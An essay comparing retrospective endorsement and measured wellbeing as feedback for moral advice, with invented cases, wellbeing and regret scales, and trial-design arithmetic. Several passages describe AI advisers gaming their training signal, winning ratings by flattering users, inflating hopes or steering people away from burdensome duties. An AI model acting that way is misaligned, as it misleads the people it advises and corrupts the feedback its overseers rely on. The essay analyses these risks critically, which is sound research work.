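# Retrospective endorsement and measured wellbeing as feedback on moral advice

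## Two ways to judge moral advice after the fact

Moral advice is a recommendation about what someone ought to do when duties to others or questions of right and wrong are at stake. People have long asked friends, relatives and clergy for it, and many now ask AI systems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found users asking it "am I wrong", "who is right" and "what should I do" about the people in their lives. In the conversations their classifier flagged as handing moral judgement to Claude, nearly all users asked outright for a verdict and few argued with it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a UK trial whose participants reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships, but also an experiment in which people took up moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly.

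Some months after moral advice is given, we can ask the recipient (the person who sought the advice and then followed or declined it) whether it was good. We can also measure how the recipient's life is going without mentioning the advice. These methods can lead to different conclusions, as two invented cases show.

Ana once promised a friend that she would care for his disabled son if he no longer could. The friend falls ill, and Ana asks an adviser whether she really has to do this. The adviser tells her to keep her promise, and she does. Her rating of her life satisfaction falls from 7 out of 10 to 5. A year later, she says she was right to keep the promise.

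Ben runs a firm with a partner and finds a mistake he made in its books, which nobody else would have found. His adviser tells him to admit it. He does, and his partner ends the partnership. Ben's satisfaction falls from 7 to 5. Nobody has yet asked him what he thinks of the advice.

Ana's answer is a retrospective endorsement, meaning the recipient's later judgement that following the advice was the right thing to do. She is judging one decision, and she can endorse it even if she is tired, short of money and sorry that the friend ever fell ill. The fall from 7 to 5 is a change in measured wellbeing, a score of how someone's life or mood is going, taken without asking about the advice. Researchers who study AI systems already collect such scores. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used standard questionnaires to measure participants'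 general wellbeing, loneliness, social connectedness, and depression and anxiety before and after a month of conversations with an AI. A participant could complete all of them without thinking about the AI's recommendations.

Strictly, "worse off" means worse off than the recipient would have been after acting otherwise. Nobody observes this counterfactual, but for the invented cases we can stipulate that Ana and Ben would both have stayed at 7. The two measures then combine in four ways.

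| | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|
| **Endorses the advice** | A woman follows advice to apologise to her brother for an old wrong. They make up, she is happier, and she says the apology was right. | Ana keeps her promise, is less satisfied with her life, and says she was right. |
| **Does not endorse it** | A man follows advice that he may break a promise to his sister and take a job abroad. He thrives there, and comes to think he did wrong. | Ben owns up and loses the partnership, if he then decides that he should have kept quiet. |

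Both measures give the same verdict on the advice to the woman who apologised. They disagree about Ana and the man who went abroad, because a wellbeing score counts against the advice she stands by and in favour of the advice he regrets. Ana and Ben also get the same wellbeing score, whatever Ben later thinks of the advice he was given.

Both measures come only from the person who received the advice. Ana owes it to her friend to keep the promise she made him, but neither measure includes anything from him or his son, or from Ben's partner, who may be much better off for knowing. This matters more for moral advice than for advice about diets, for example, because moral advice is often meant to protect people other than the person who asked for it.

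### What "better off" means

Whether Ana has lost anything depends on what wellbeing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to useful for getting something else, and separates it from moral value. Even if a donation to charity is morally good and good for the people it helps, it may or may not be good for the giver.

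Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or in some versions what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person, and not only because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires.

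A hedonist would probably agree with the 5 for Ana's year, assuming the lower score reflects a less pleasant life. A desire theorist would need to know how much she wanted to be someone who keeps her word, compared with how much she wanted her evenings. On an objective list theory that includes virtue, she may have gained more than she lost. Aristotle went further and took wellbeing to consist in the exercise of virtue, which would make it very hard for right action to leave anyone worse off overall. The standard reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that one can agree that a good specimen of humanity is virtuous and still deny that this person is doing what is best for themselves.

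A life-satisfaction score doesn't measure any of this. Psychologists mostly get such scores from self-reports and daily questionnaires, and many of them assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person is contented with it. That view of wellbeing is contestable, so calling Ana "worse off" here means only that her score is lower. Her life may not have become worse for her in every sense that a philosopher might care about.

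### How a score trains an adviser

A human adviser can learn from an answer like Ana's or ignore it. When the adviser is an AI system, developers can turn the answer into a score for the advice and use that score to judge or train the system. A score used this way is called a feedback signal, and the usual way of training on one is fairly simple in outline.

As Sharma and colleagues describe it, developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. They then collect people's reactions to its answers and train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the preference model scores new answers from the language model, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now also use other material, such as examples generated from written principles, but human feedback is still central.

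The developer can choose what the score in this procedure measures. A developer could enter 1 for Ana because she endorses the advice, or −2 because her life satisfaction fell by two points. Suppose the adviser had instead told her that circumstances had changed and she could decline with a clear conscience, and her life satisfaction had stayed at 7. Scored by wellbeing, that advice would get 0, which is higher than the −2 for the original advice. A system trained on enough cases like hers and Ben's learns to talk people out of keeping burdensome promises and making awkward confessions, even if no one intended that.

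In practice the score often comes from how the user reacted in the conversation. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) spells out one method in unusual detail. A language model reads the user's reaction and marks the assistant's attempt at 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for needing adjustment or 0 for wrong, with "null" where the reaction is unclear. A later version first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict, and doesn't count sarcasm, hedging, silence or thanks for the effort rather than the result. In some of the experiments, the user is a simulated shopper who has sent the assistant to buy something and can look at what it bought. Ana ends her conversation by thanking the assistant and resolving to go through with it, but the year of care hasn't happened yet, so she has no result to judge and a careful scorer would have to mark her reaction "null".

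One can ask people to think ahead. The raters in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), who compared AI and human replies to people seeking advice online, had to imagine the person following the advice consistently over the next few months. That is better than asking whether the reply reads well, but it yields a forecast, and the rater's forecast may share the adviser's mistakes. (Hindsight feedback, a rating given after the rater has seen the real or simulated consequences of the advice, is an attempt to get round this.)

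### Why the end of the conversation is a bad time to ask

Some evidence suggests that early ratings mislead by favouring conversations that could disempower the user. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Some had what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs or that the user handed over a value judgement or a value-laden decision. These received a thumbs up more often than the average rated conversation.

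However, approval was well below average where the transcript showed that the user had adopted the assistant's value judgement or acted on its script. In a separate sample, people who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives came back with remarks like "I should have listened to my own intuition". But users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, apparently because they had not noticed anything wrong.

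I would not — and nobody should — read the drop in approval as a clean measurement of hindsight.

The signs used to classify a conversation as acted upon often included expressions of regret, so the category partly selects for low ratings. The ratings also cover whole conversations, come only from people who chose to rate, and can't show how the same users would have rated a different answer. The data support a narrower claim, that a thumbs up given before a person acts is weak evidence that they will be content with having acted.

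It is less clear how much this affects the trained assistant. In the same paper, the researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had a standard preference model pick the best. Picking from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so the preference model neither favored them as strongly as the raw thumbs ratings would suggest nor selected against them. The researchers acknowledge that the prompts were unrepresentative by design and that the automated grader was noisy.

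The obvious remedy is to ask later. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) proposed this for recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on video sites and social media. They argued that informed and considered judgements, perhaps made in retrospect, are better than immediate ones, and pointed out that many people watch more television than they afterwards endorse. They suggested showing users a summary of their past month, giving them time to reflect, and asking them to rate how well it matched their goals. They also discussed wellbeing metrics, so both measures had been discussed for AI systems by 2021. Television is an easier case than Ana's, though, because a wasted evening mainly affects the viewer, who is well placed to say whether they regret it, while Ana's decision was largely about someone else.

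Waiting also helps only if something eventually settles the matter. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, note that feedback on advice may arrive late, may be mixed up with other causes, or may never arrive, as on interpersonal matters that nobody decisively resolves. In their experiments, students answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some students and always wrong for others. When the students never learned the correct answers, the adviser persuaded them on the fifth question 90% of the time if it had been right in the first four and 89% of the time if it had been wrong.

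Telling students the correct answer after each conversation changed this. A follow-up randomly assigned students to get this feedback or not, and ended on a question they had confidently got right. Among those who got feedback, the adviser with the good record persuaded 67% and the one with the bad record 21%. These were factual questions with an answer key, and Jones and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results carry over to ethics, where people hold stronger views. Still, moral advice looks more like the condition without feedback, because nobody will show Ana the correct answer. The closest substitutes are her own later judgement and a record of how her life went.

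This raises two questions. The first is whether endorsement captures something that measured wellbeing misses. Ana may say "yes" because she recognizes the worth of keeping a promise that lowered her life satisfaction by two points, or only because she needs to feel that the drop achieved something. The second is whether endorsement can still be trusted once an adviser is rewarded for it. An adviser that stays in touch with Ana all year, and is rewarded when she says she was right, can earn that reward by giving good advice or by telling her every week how admirable she is.

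## How measuring wellbeing scores advice

To score the advice Ben got by his wellbeing, a researcher needs his answers to a wellbeing question from before he confessed and from some months later, and a comparison group of similar people who got different advice. The choice of question, timing and comparison group can each change the score, sometimes from a loss to a gain.

### What the questionnaires ask

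The simplest measure is a single question about life as a whole. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, from 0 to 10, and Ana's 7 and 5 are answers to this kind of question. She decides for herself how much a free evening counts against a friendship. The same office also asks how far people feel that the things they do in life are worthwhile. Ana might rate that higher than before, even though her satisfaction fell over the year.

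In mood sampling, researchers instead contact people repeatedly, often daily, and ask how they feel at present. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used eleven daily surveys to record people's emotional state, how many people they had dealt with, and how long they had spent socialising and working. The average of many such reports shows how pleasant someone's days were and depends very little on memory.

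The WHO-5, a short World Health Organization index, measures wellbeing over the last two weeks. People rate five positive statements, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed", from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). Researchers add up the ratings and multiply by 4 to get a score out of 100, and they treat a change of 10 points as clinically relevant, according to *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients*, a trial with people who had recently left psychiatric hospital, states that a score below 50 suggests poor wellbeing and a need for further assessment. It also reports that the index identifies 93% of people with depression and correctly rules it out in 83% of those without it.

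The PHQ-2 and GAD-2 screen only for illness. Each has two questions, the PHQ-2 about symptoms of depression and the GAD-2 about symptoms of anxiety, and a score of 3 or more on either is a reason to look further. They would help to show whether a year of care had made Ana ill, but they could miss a change from very happy to all right, because she could score zero both times.

Momentary mood and remembered satisfaction can differ over the same year. Ana would often be tired or eating dinner late when she answered a daily survey, so her average would be poor. When she rates her life as a whole, she chooses what to remember and how much it matters, and the boy's first term at a new school may outweigh a hundred tired evenings. Someone who broke a promise might show the opposite pattern, enjoying most days but rating his life low whenever he stops to think about it. A hedonist has reason to prefer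 the daily reports, while anyone who thinks a life goes well when the person living it is content with it has reason to prefer the overall rating. However, the overall rating can also shift with whatever is on the person's mind when answering.

A pleasant experience may also have no lasting benefit. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, participants rated a warm, relationship-seeking AI as more engaging than a cool one, by 11 points on a 100-point scale after the first conversation. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, and a month of conversations had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological and social health. The engagement ratings were of the AI, not of participants' own mood, so they are only a rough guide to Ana's case.

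Whether advice appears to improve wellbeing can depend on which scale researchers use. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread). Emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly. Had the users been following advice to give up AI for a fortnight, that advice would have looked like a small success on the loneliness scale but shown no clear benefit on the others. Researchers therefore do well to name their main scale before they see any results, as Zhao and colleagues did.

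### From advice to action

A before-and-after comparison isn't enough to show how the advice affected wellbeing. Ana's satisfaction might have dropped whatever she did about her friend's son, because her friend has fallen seriously ill. The comparison can also make advice look better than it was, because people often ask for advice when things are going badly, and bad patches often pass anyway.

The standard remedy is to assign the advice at random, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else. But people don't always follow advice, so some who are told to confess will keep quiet, and others will confess without being told. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this kind of experiment an encouragement design with noncompliance and treats it as the experimental model for a family of statistical methods. Comparing the people who confessed with those who didn't would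 lose the benefit of randomising, since people with forgiving partners are probably readier to confess.

There is a way to recover the effect of acting:

**effect of acting = difference in mean wellbeing between the two advised groups ÷ difference in the share who acted**

Suppose 1,000 people have each hidden a mistake from a business partner. An adviser tells 500 of them, picked at random, to confess, and gives the other 500 a neutral summary of the considerations. Here are invented results for both groups six months later:

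| | Told to confess | Given a neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Share who confessed | 60% | 20% |
| Mean life satisfaction | 6.4 | 6.6 |

The difference in satisfaction is −0.2 and the difference in the share who confessed is 0.4, so the estimated effect of confessing is −0.2 ÷ 0.4 = −0.5.

To see why the division works, think of both groups as the same mixture of people. About 20% would confess whatever the adviser said, 40% would keep quiet whatever the adviser said, and 40% confess only if told to. If the advice makes no difference to anyone whose behaviour it doesn't change, the whole drop of 0.2 comes from the persuadable 40%, and their own average drop must be 0.5. Economists call these people compliers, and the result the local average treatment effect. As *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains, the data can't give the effect for the other two kinds without further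 assumptions, because nobody observes the stubborn confessing or the determined keeping quiet. The −0.5 therefore may not apply to Ben, if he would have owned up anyway. (The economist Steven Levitt used similar reasoning when he let a coin toss nudge people towards or away from big changes in their lives.)

The calculation needs two assumptions besides random assignment. The first is that nobody does the opposite of what the adviser says out of defiance, although some people surely react that way to being told what they ought to do. The second, known as the exclusion restriction, is that the advice affects wellbeing only by changing what people do.

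### When being told is what hurts

*Instrumental Variables* (2014) describes the exclusion restriction as the most critical of these assumptions and usually the most controversial. In its example, doctors received a letter encouraging them to give flu vaccinations, and researchers then looked at the patients' health. The letter might still affect the health of a patient who would have been vaccinated anyway, because it could prompt the doctor to give other advice, such as to avoid exposure. It would be less likely to affect a patient who would have gone unvaccinated either way. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) reanalysed data from a flu-vaccine encouragement study. It cites an earlier analysis of the same data by Hirano and colleagues (2000) for the view that the assumption is more plausible for the second kind of patient ("never-takers") than for the first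 ("always-takers").

With moral advice it is probably the other way round. Someone who was already going to confess hears an adviser agree with them. But being told "you ought to confess" can hurt a person who was never going to, because they now have an adviser's word that they are wronging their partner and may remember it every morning at the office.

This could badly distort the estimate in the invented example. Suppose guilt from the advice lowers life satisfaction by 0.3 points for each person who would never confess. They are 40% of the group, so they account for 0.12 of the 0.2-point drop. The people whom the advice persuaded, also 40% of the group, account for the other 0.08, so the true effect of confessing is −0.08 ÷ 0.4 = −0.2, not −0.5. If guilt lowers satisfaction by 0.5 points, it accounts for the whole drop and confessing did no harm. If guilt lowers it by 0.6 points, confessing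 raised satisfaction by 0.1, but the formula still gives −0.5.

A researcher could try to measure the guilt separately by giving the same advice to people who can no longer act on it, perhaps because the partner has died. This would give only a rough measure, since guilt may feel quite different when you can still tell the person.

Another option is to skip the division and report the −0.2 as the effect of *giving* the advice. This needs no exclusion restriction, and it suits judging an adviser, who chooses what to say but not what people do about it. However, it also lowers the adviser's score when people ignore the advice and feel guilty. If a man goes on deceiving his partner and feels bad about it, it seems odd to count that against whoever told him to stop.

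### The UK AI Security Institute trial

The largest test of this kind on AI advice that people used in their own lives comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Each person talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes and came back two to three weeks later.

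The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions. In eight of them, participants talked to an AI about a problem with their health, career or relationships. These eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the AI's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether the AI could see the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, 256 people talked about a hobby or interest. A separate model screened the AI's messages and had the AI rewrite any that looked harmful. Manual review later put these at 0.09% of the AI's messages.

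Participants filled in a long set of questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it, and at the follow-up. These included the WHO-5, the Office for National Statistics questions, the PHQ-2 and GAD-2, and scales for mood, sleep, physical symptoms and social life. The researchers combined 90 items into a single wellbeing score. It accounted for 27.3% of the variation in the answers, so the headline result leaves out much of what the questionnaires recorded.

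At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the controls. They didn't seem much more cautious when more was at stake, since more than 60% still reported following advice that an automated grader had classed as high-stakes.

Their wellbeing did not improve relative to the controls. Straight after the conversation it was 0.09 lower, on a scale where one unit is roughly one standard deviation (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04). The controls had just spent 20 minutes on their favourite subject, which makes the early dip less alarming. Averages can hide harm to a minority, so the researchers counted how many people's depression or anxiety scores had clearly worsened. The proportion was about 6–8% in every condition, including the control.

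People who said they had followed the advice reported a greater improvement at the follow-up than people who hadn't, by 0.11, but the gap was larger for hobby advice, at 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who were already motivated to change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, and that some may have reported both because they thought the researchers expected it.

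Participants in the trial also answered the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Followers' ratings were about one point higher than non-followers' on a five-point scale, and the gap was nearly the same for personal advice (1.00) and hobby advice (0.98). The wording may explain part of the gap, because someone who followed nothing has no "advice you followed" to rate. Unlike a wellbeing scale, the question mentions the advice, but it covers only feelings, so it measures neither wellbeing on its own nor endorsement. For example, Ana could answer "no" and still say that she was right to keep her promise.

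Luettgau and colleagues report no outcome question about whether people stood by the advice or thought following it had been right. Straight after the conversation, participants did rate things like how safe and relevant the advice was, how confident they were in it, and whether they intended to follow it, but these were forecasts made before anyone had acted.

Very little of the advice can have been about moral questions. Participants chose among topics such as sleep, exercise, job security and making friends. Of the 48 questions meant to help them pick a problem, only one was directly about wrongs they might have done: "Have you done things to hurt others that you might regret?" The trial is strong evidence that one conversation with GPT-4o about everyday problems had about the same effect on average wellbeing as a chat about hobbies. It is much weaker evidence about advice on confessions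 and promises, which may burden the recipient more and may benefit someone else instead.

The encouragement estimator doesn't fit the main comparison either. It would divide −0.02 by the 16-point difference in following, but following a tip about watercolours isn't the same as following advice about a marriage. The personalised and non-personalised conditions are a better test because everyone in them discussed a personal problem. When the AI had access to personal details, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. Dividing 0.05 by 0.041 puts the effect of following advice at about 1.2, roughly eleven times the raw gap between followers and non-followers.

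That is hard to believe of tips about sleep and job applications. The 4-point difference in following the advice is also uncertain, so any ratio calculated from it is unstable. People may well have felt better just from talking to an AI that knew their situation, whether or not they followed its advice. If so, the exclusion restriction fails even without any moral pressure.

### How many people a trial needs

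Luettgau and colleagues did no formal calculation of how many people they needed, and modelled their sample on similar studies. A standard formula for comparing two equal groups is:

**people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²**

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* if it exists. For a difference of 0.05, about what personalisation achieved in the UK trial, the formula gives 15.68 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,270 people per group.

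A difference of 0.05 standard deviations is small. If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, it is one point out of 100, the average gain if one person in four ticked one box higher on one of the five statements. An app built to lift mood can have a much larger effect. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a gain in positive mood of 0.33 standard deviations after six weeks, which a trial needs about 145 people per group to detect. Zhao and colleagues planned their study around an effect of 0.3. Moral advice isn't designed to lift mood, and some recipients will gain while others lose, so its average effect on their wellbeing could easily be small.

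A trial needs many more participants when some people ignore the advice. In the invented trial, the advice changed what 40% of people did. If confessing shifts wellbeing by 0.05, the two groups' average wellbeing will differ by only 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and the trial will need about 39,200 people in each group.

Measuring wellbeing before as well as after reduces the number of people needed, because researchers can adjust for initial differences. In the UK trial, wellbeing scores at different times had a correlation of at least 0.89. At 0.89, adjusting for the first score cuts the number needed per group from 6,270 to about 1,300. Over a year the correlation would probably be lower, and at 0.6 the number is about 4,000. The UK trial had only 256 controls. Judging by the width of its follow-up interval, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.08, so it may well have missed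 an effect of 0.05 in either direction.

### Who is still there a year later

These figures count only people who answer the final survey. About 95% of participants in the UK trial answered theirs, but they waited only two or three weeks, and the researchers paid them a higher hourly rate for the second session. The downside of Ana's promise takes a year to appear, so a survey would have to come much later to detect it.

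*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and tried to reach them again about twelve months later. Only 439 (37.1%) answered. At that rate, a trial that needs 6,270 people per group at the end has to recruit about 16,900 per group at the start.

The researchers could not contact most of the missing people, because nearly 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Fewer than 500 people remained, and about nine in ten of them took part again. A study that keeps its own contact details might therefore retain many more participants.

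The people who returned still differed from those who didn't. Based on the coefficients Zhang and colleagues report, the odds of returning were about 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher wellbeing at the start, and about 37% lower for each standard deviation of heavier chatbot use. People who had completed many earlier studies on Prolific were more likely to return. The researchers used a standard correction that models who returned and adjusts the results, but they acknowledge that it can't remove bias from factors they didn't measure.

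People who receive moral advice have particular reasons to drop out of a study of its effects. If Ben comes to blame his adviser for the end of the partnership, he may not want to answer the adviser's survey. In the invented trial, the group told to confess had a mean satisfaction of 6.4 and the other group 6.6. If the unhappiest fifth of the first group, with a mean of 4, dropped out, the rest would average 7.0. Advice that lowered satisfaction by 0.2 points would then appear to have raised it by 0.4.

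Uneven losses of this kind occur, though not always for that reason. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 85.9% of the people assigned to two weeks without AI completed the final survey of the intervention, compared with 74.3% of those assigned to one day. Money may have contributed to the gap, since the first group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining and the second only $5.71. The researchers got similar results when they reweighted the data to account for the gap.

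### The people nobody surveyed

Even with perfect follow-up, the score leaves out Ben's partner and everyone else the advice affected. Zhang and colleagues similarly worry that when users spend time with AI companions instead of family or friends, those people lose company and support too. Their study, like the UK trial, surveyed only the users.

A researcher could ask recipients to name the person most affected by their decision and then survey that person too. This might be simple in Ana's case, and the score for her advice could then include the wellbeing of her friend and his son. The score still wouldn't reflect the idea, which the philosopher W. D. Ross defended, that she owes it to her friend to keep her promise even if breaking it would do slightly more good overall. Ben's case is harder because researchers would have to contact partners who didn't hear a confession to compare them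 with partners who did, and a letter asking a man to join a study of people whose business partners recently sought moral advice may well reveal the secret.

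## How asking for endorsement works, and its ordinary errors

Asking Ana whether she was right looks much easier than measuring her wellbeing. It takes one question and no score from before her decision, and her answer is about the promise, not everything else that happened that year. But her answer depends on who asks, when, in what words, and what she has learned since. Common errors of memory and judgement can also distort it, even if nobody tries to influence her.

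### Four questions that sound alike

A researcher could ask Ana in at least four ways whether she stands by the advice, and she could answer each differently without contradicting herself.

| Question | What Ana might say | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Are you glad it happened? | No | She wishes her friend had never fallen ill. |
| Would you do it again? | Not now | She has less money and energy than a year ago. |
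| Was it the right decision? | Yes | She had promised. |
| Was it good advice, given what was known at the time? | Not entirely | The adviser never asked whether the boy's aunt could help. |

The question about gladness doesn't make clear what "it" refers to. Ana may say no because she is thinking of the illness, or yes because she is thinking of the boy, whom she has come to love. Neither answer is about her decision. Even being glad you did something need not show that you should have done it, as the philosopher Elizabeth Harman has argued.

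"Would you do it again?" doesn't specify what the person would know the second time. Ben might say he would confess again if he imagines not knowing how his partner will react, but not if he imagines knowing that the partnership will end. The question can also sound like a request to do it again. After a year of care, Ana may say no because she feels it is somebody else's turn.

Asking whether someone made the right decision comes closest to retrospective endorsement, but people also use "the right decision" in a non-moral sense, as when they talk about a mortgage. A researcher who wants Ana's moral judgement could ask whether keeping the promise was morally right and, separately, whether it was good for her.

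Ana judges the adviser only when she answers the question about advice. An adviser might reason well from what Ana said and still recommend the wrong thing because she never mentioned the aunt, or might give a careless answer that happened to be right. The question about advice looks like the fairest one for training an adviser, but it is also the hardest to answer, because Ana has to remember what she and the adviser knew a year ago and ignore what she has learned since.

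### The Decision Regret Scale

Medical researchers have a standard instrument for asking people about past decisions, the Decision Regret Scale. In *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (2003), Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues tested its five statements on four groups of patients who had made different decisions about their care. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute publishes the scale and describes it, on its *Decision Regret Scale* page, as a measure of "distress or remorse" after a healthcare decision.

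Patients answer each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* sets out the scoring. Researchers subtract 1 from each answer and multiply by 25, which gives a number from 0 to 100. They reverse the numbers for the two statements that criticise the decision, so that a high number always means more regret, and then average all five. Here is how Ana might score:

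| Statement, in short | Ana's answer | Regret points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Strongly agree | 0 |
| I regret the choice | Disagree | 25 |
| I would choose the same again | Agree | 25 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Agree | 75 |
| The decision was wise | Neither agree nor disagree | 50 |

Her points add up to 175, so her score is 175 ÷ 5 = 35. The scale has no official cut-off, but according to *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, researchers commonly treat a score above 25 as an important level of regret. Ana would count as having important regret, even though she strongly agrees that she made the right decision.

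The statement about harm puts the score above the cut-off. The other four average exactly 25, which is not above it. The harm statement may belong in a scale for patients, who usually choose a treatment for their own benefit. For moral advice, it mixes endorsement with a report of how the recipient's life went. A study that compared this score with wellbeing would find some agreement just because both include harm to the recipient. Researchers could avoid this by separately reporting the answer about the right decision.

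Even with the harm statement included, regret and quality of life are only loosely related. *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* summarises the original validation, in which the scale's correlation with overall quality of life was between −0.30 and −0.25. Squared, these figures mean that the two measures share only about 6–9% of their variation. The scale's correlation with satisfaction with the decision was stronger, between −0.67 and −0.40. Among patients, then, asking about a decision measures something that a quality-of-life score mostly misses, though we can't tell from these correlations whether it is moral judgement.

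The original validation did not check whether people give the same answers when asked twice. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*, used data from 704 patients and found a test–retest reliability of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is acceptable for comparing groups, but one person's score could change noticeably for no important reason. The scale also seems to work outside medicine. Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, gave it to 2,534 Italian students to measure everyday regret and found that its items were statistically consistent with each other. It would still need testing on decisions like Ana's, where the main beneficiary is someone else.

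### Whom to ask, and when

Ana may give her adviser a politer answer than she would give a stranger, and if her friend asks whether she regrets her promise, she can hardly say yes. Medical studies have a milder version of this problem. *Decision regret and long-term weight evolution following laparoscopic sleeve gastrectomy* used face-to-face interviews and phone calls to ask patients about weight-loss surgery they had undergone to qualify for a kidney transplant. Some patients may find it awkward to express regret to people connected with their care. An anonymous form would reduce the awkwardness, but it wouldn't undo any influence an adviser had already deliberately exerted.

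The questions may need new wording when someone else answers them. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* found thirteen studies that gave the five statements to relatives, although researchers had validated them only in patients. In another study, the researchers replaced the statement about regretting the choice with one about wishing the patient had chosen a different surgeon. A relative could agree with one and disagree with the other. A questionnaire for Ana's friend would have the same problem, since he might think she was right to keep her promise but wish she had told him sooner that she was struggling.

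PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, a guide for health researchers, recommends asking when the person can reflect on the decision's effects. It also says the scale suits a single, distinct decision better than a continuing course of treatment. Ben's confession was a single decision, and he could judge it once he knew his partner's reaction. Ana decided once, but she also has to decide every week whether to carry on, and her answer after a bad night may differ from her answer after the boy's birthday. A researcher could reduce this problem by asking her several times, on dates chosen in advance.

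The endorsement rate also depends on whether researchers question everyone who received the advice or only the people who followed it. In the invented trial, 300 of the 500 people told to confess did so, compared with 100 of the 500 who got a neutral summary. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in each group who would have confessed anyway later say they were right to confess, as do 120 of the 200 who confessed only because of the advice. If researchers question only those who confessed, endorsement is 80% in the neutral group (80 of 100) but 67% in the advised group (200 of 300).

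If researchers ask only people who confessed whether it was right, advice to confess could appear to have made people less content with confessing when it had only persuaded some less certain people to do it. An adviser trained on this score would learn to recommend confession only to people already determined to confess. Researchers can keep the groups comparable by asking everyone, including those who kept quiet, whether confessing was or would have been right.

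For a comparison of two percentages, the usual formula for the number of people needed is:

**people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in each group who endorse the advice. Telling 65% from 60% requires 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.24) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,470 people per group. If only 37% of people answered a year later, as in the Character.AI survey, researchers would have to recruit almost 4,000 per group.

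That is far fewer than the 6,270 needed to detect a wellbeing difference of 0.05 standard deviations, but the comparison makes endorsement look more sensitive than it is, because a gap of five percentage points here is about 0.10 standard deviations, which is twice as large. Researchers also can't adjust for an earlier answer to the same question, because nobody can look back on a decision before making it. A larger sample reduces only random error, so it won't correct the result if most people misjudge their decisions in the same direction.

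### Hindsight feedback in AI training

Developers who train an AI adviser can't usually wait a year for each rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed simulating the wait. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and in their main test, a chatbot helps a customer to choose a product:

1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a list of their features, which the customer can't see.
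2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves with nothing.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the new television has the 8K resolution that the customer needed.
4. A rater who has seen both the conversation and the outcome compares the service with that of another chatbot and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like those that raters preferred.

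Without the third step, the rater's forecast depends partly on what the chatbot said, so a chatbot can get a higher rating by making the customer too hopeful. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating doesn't raise its rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because the chatbot's answers don't affect the simulation's errors.

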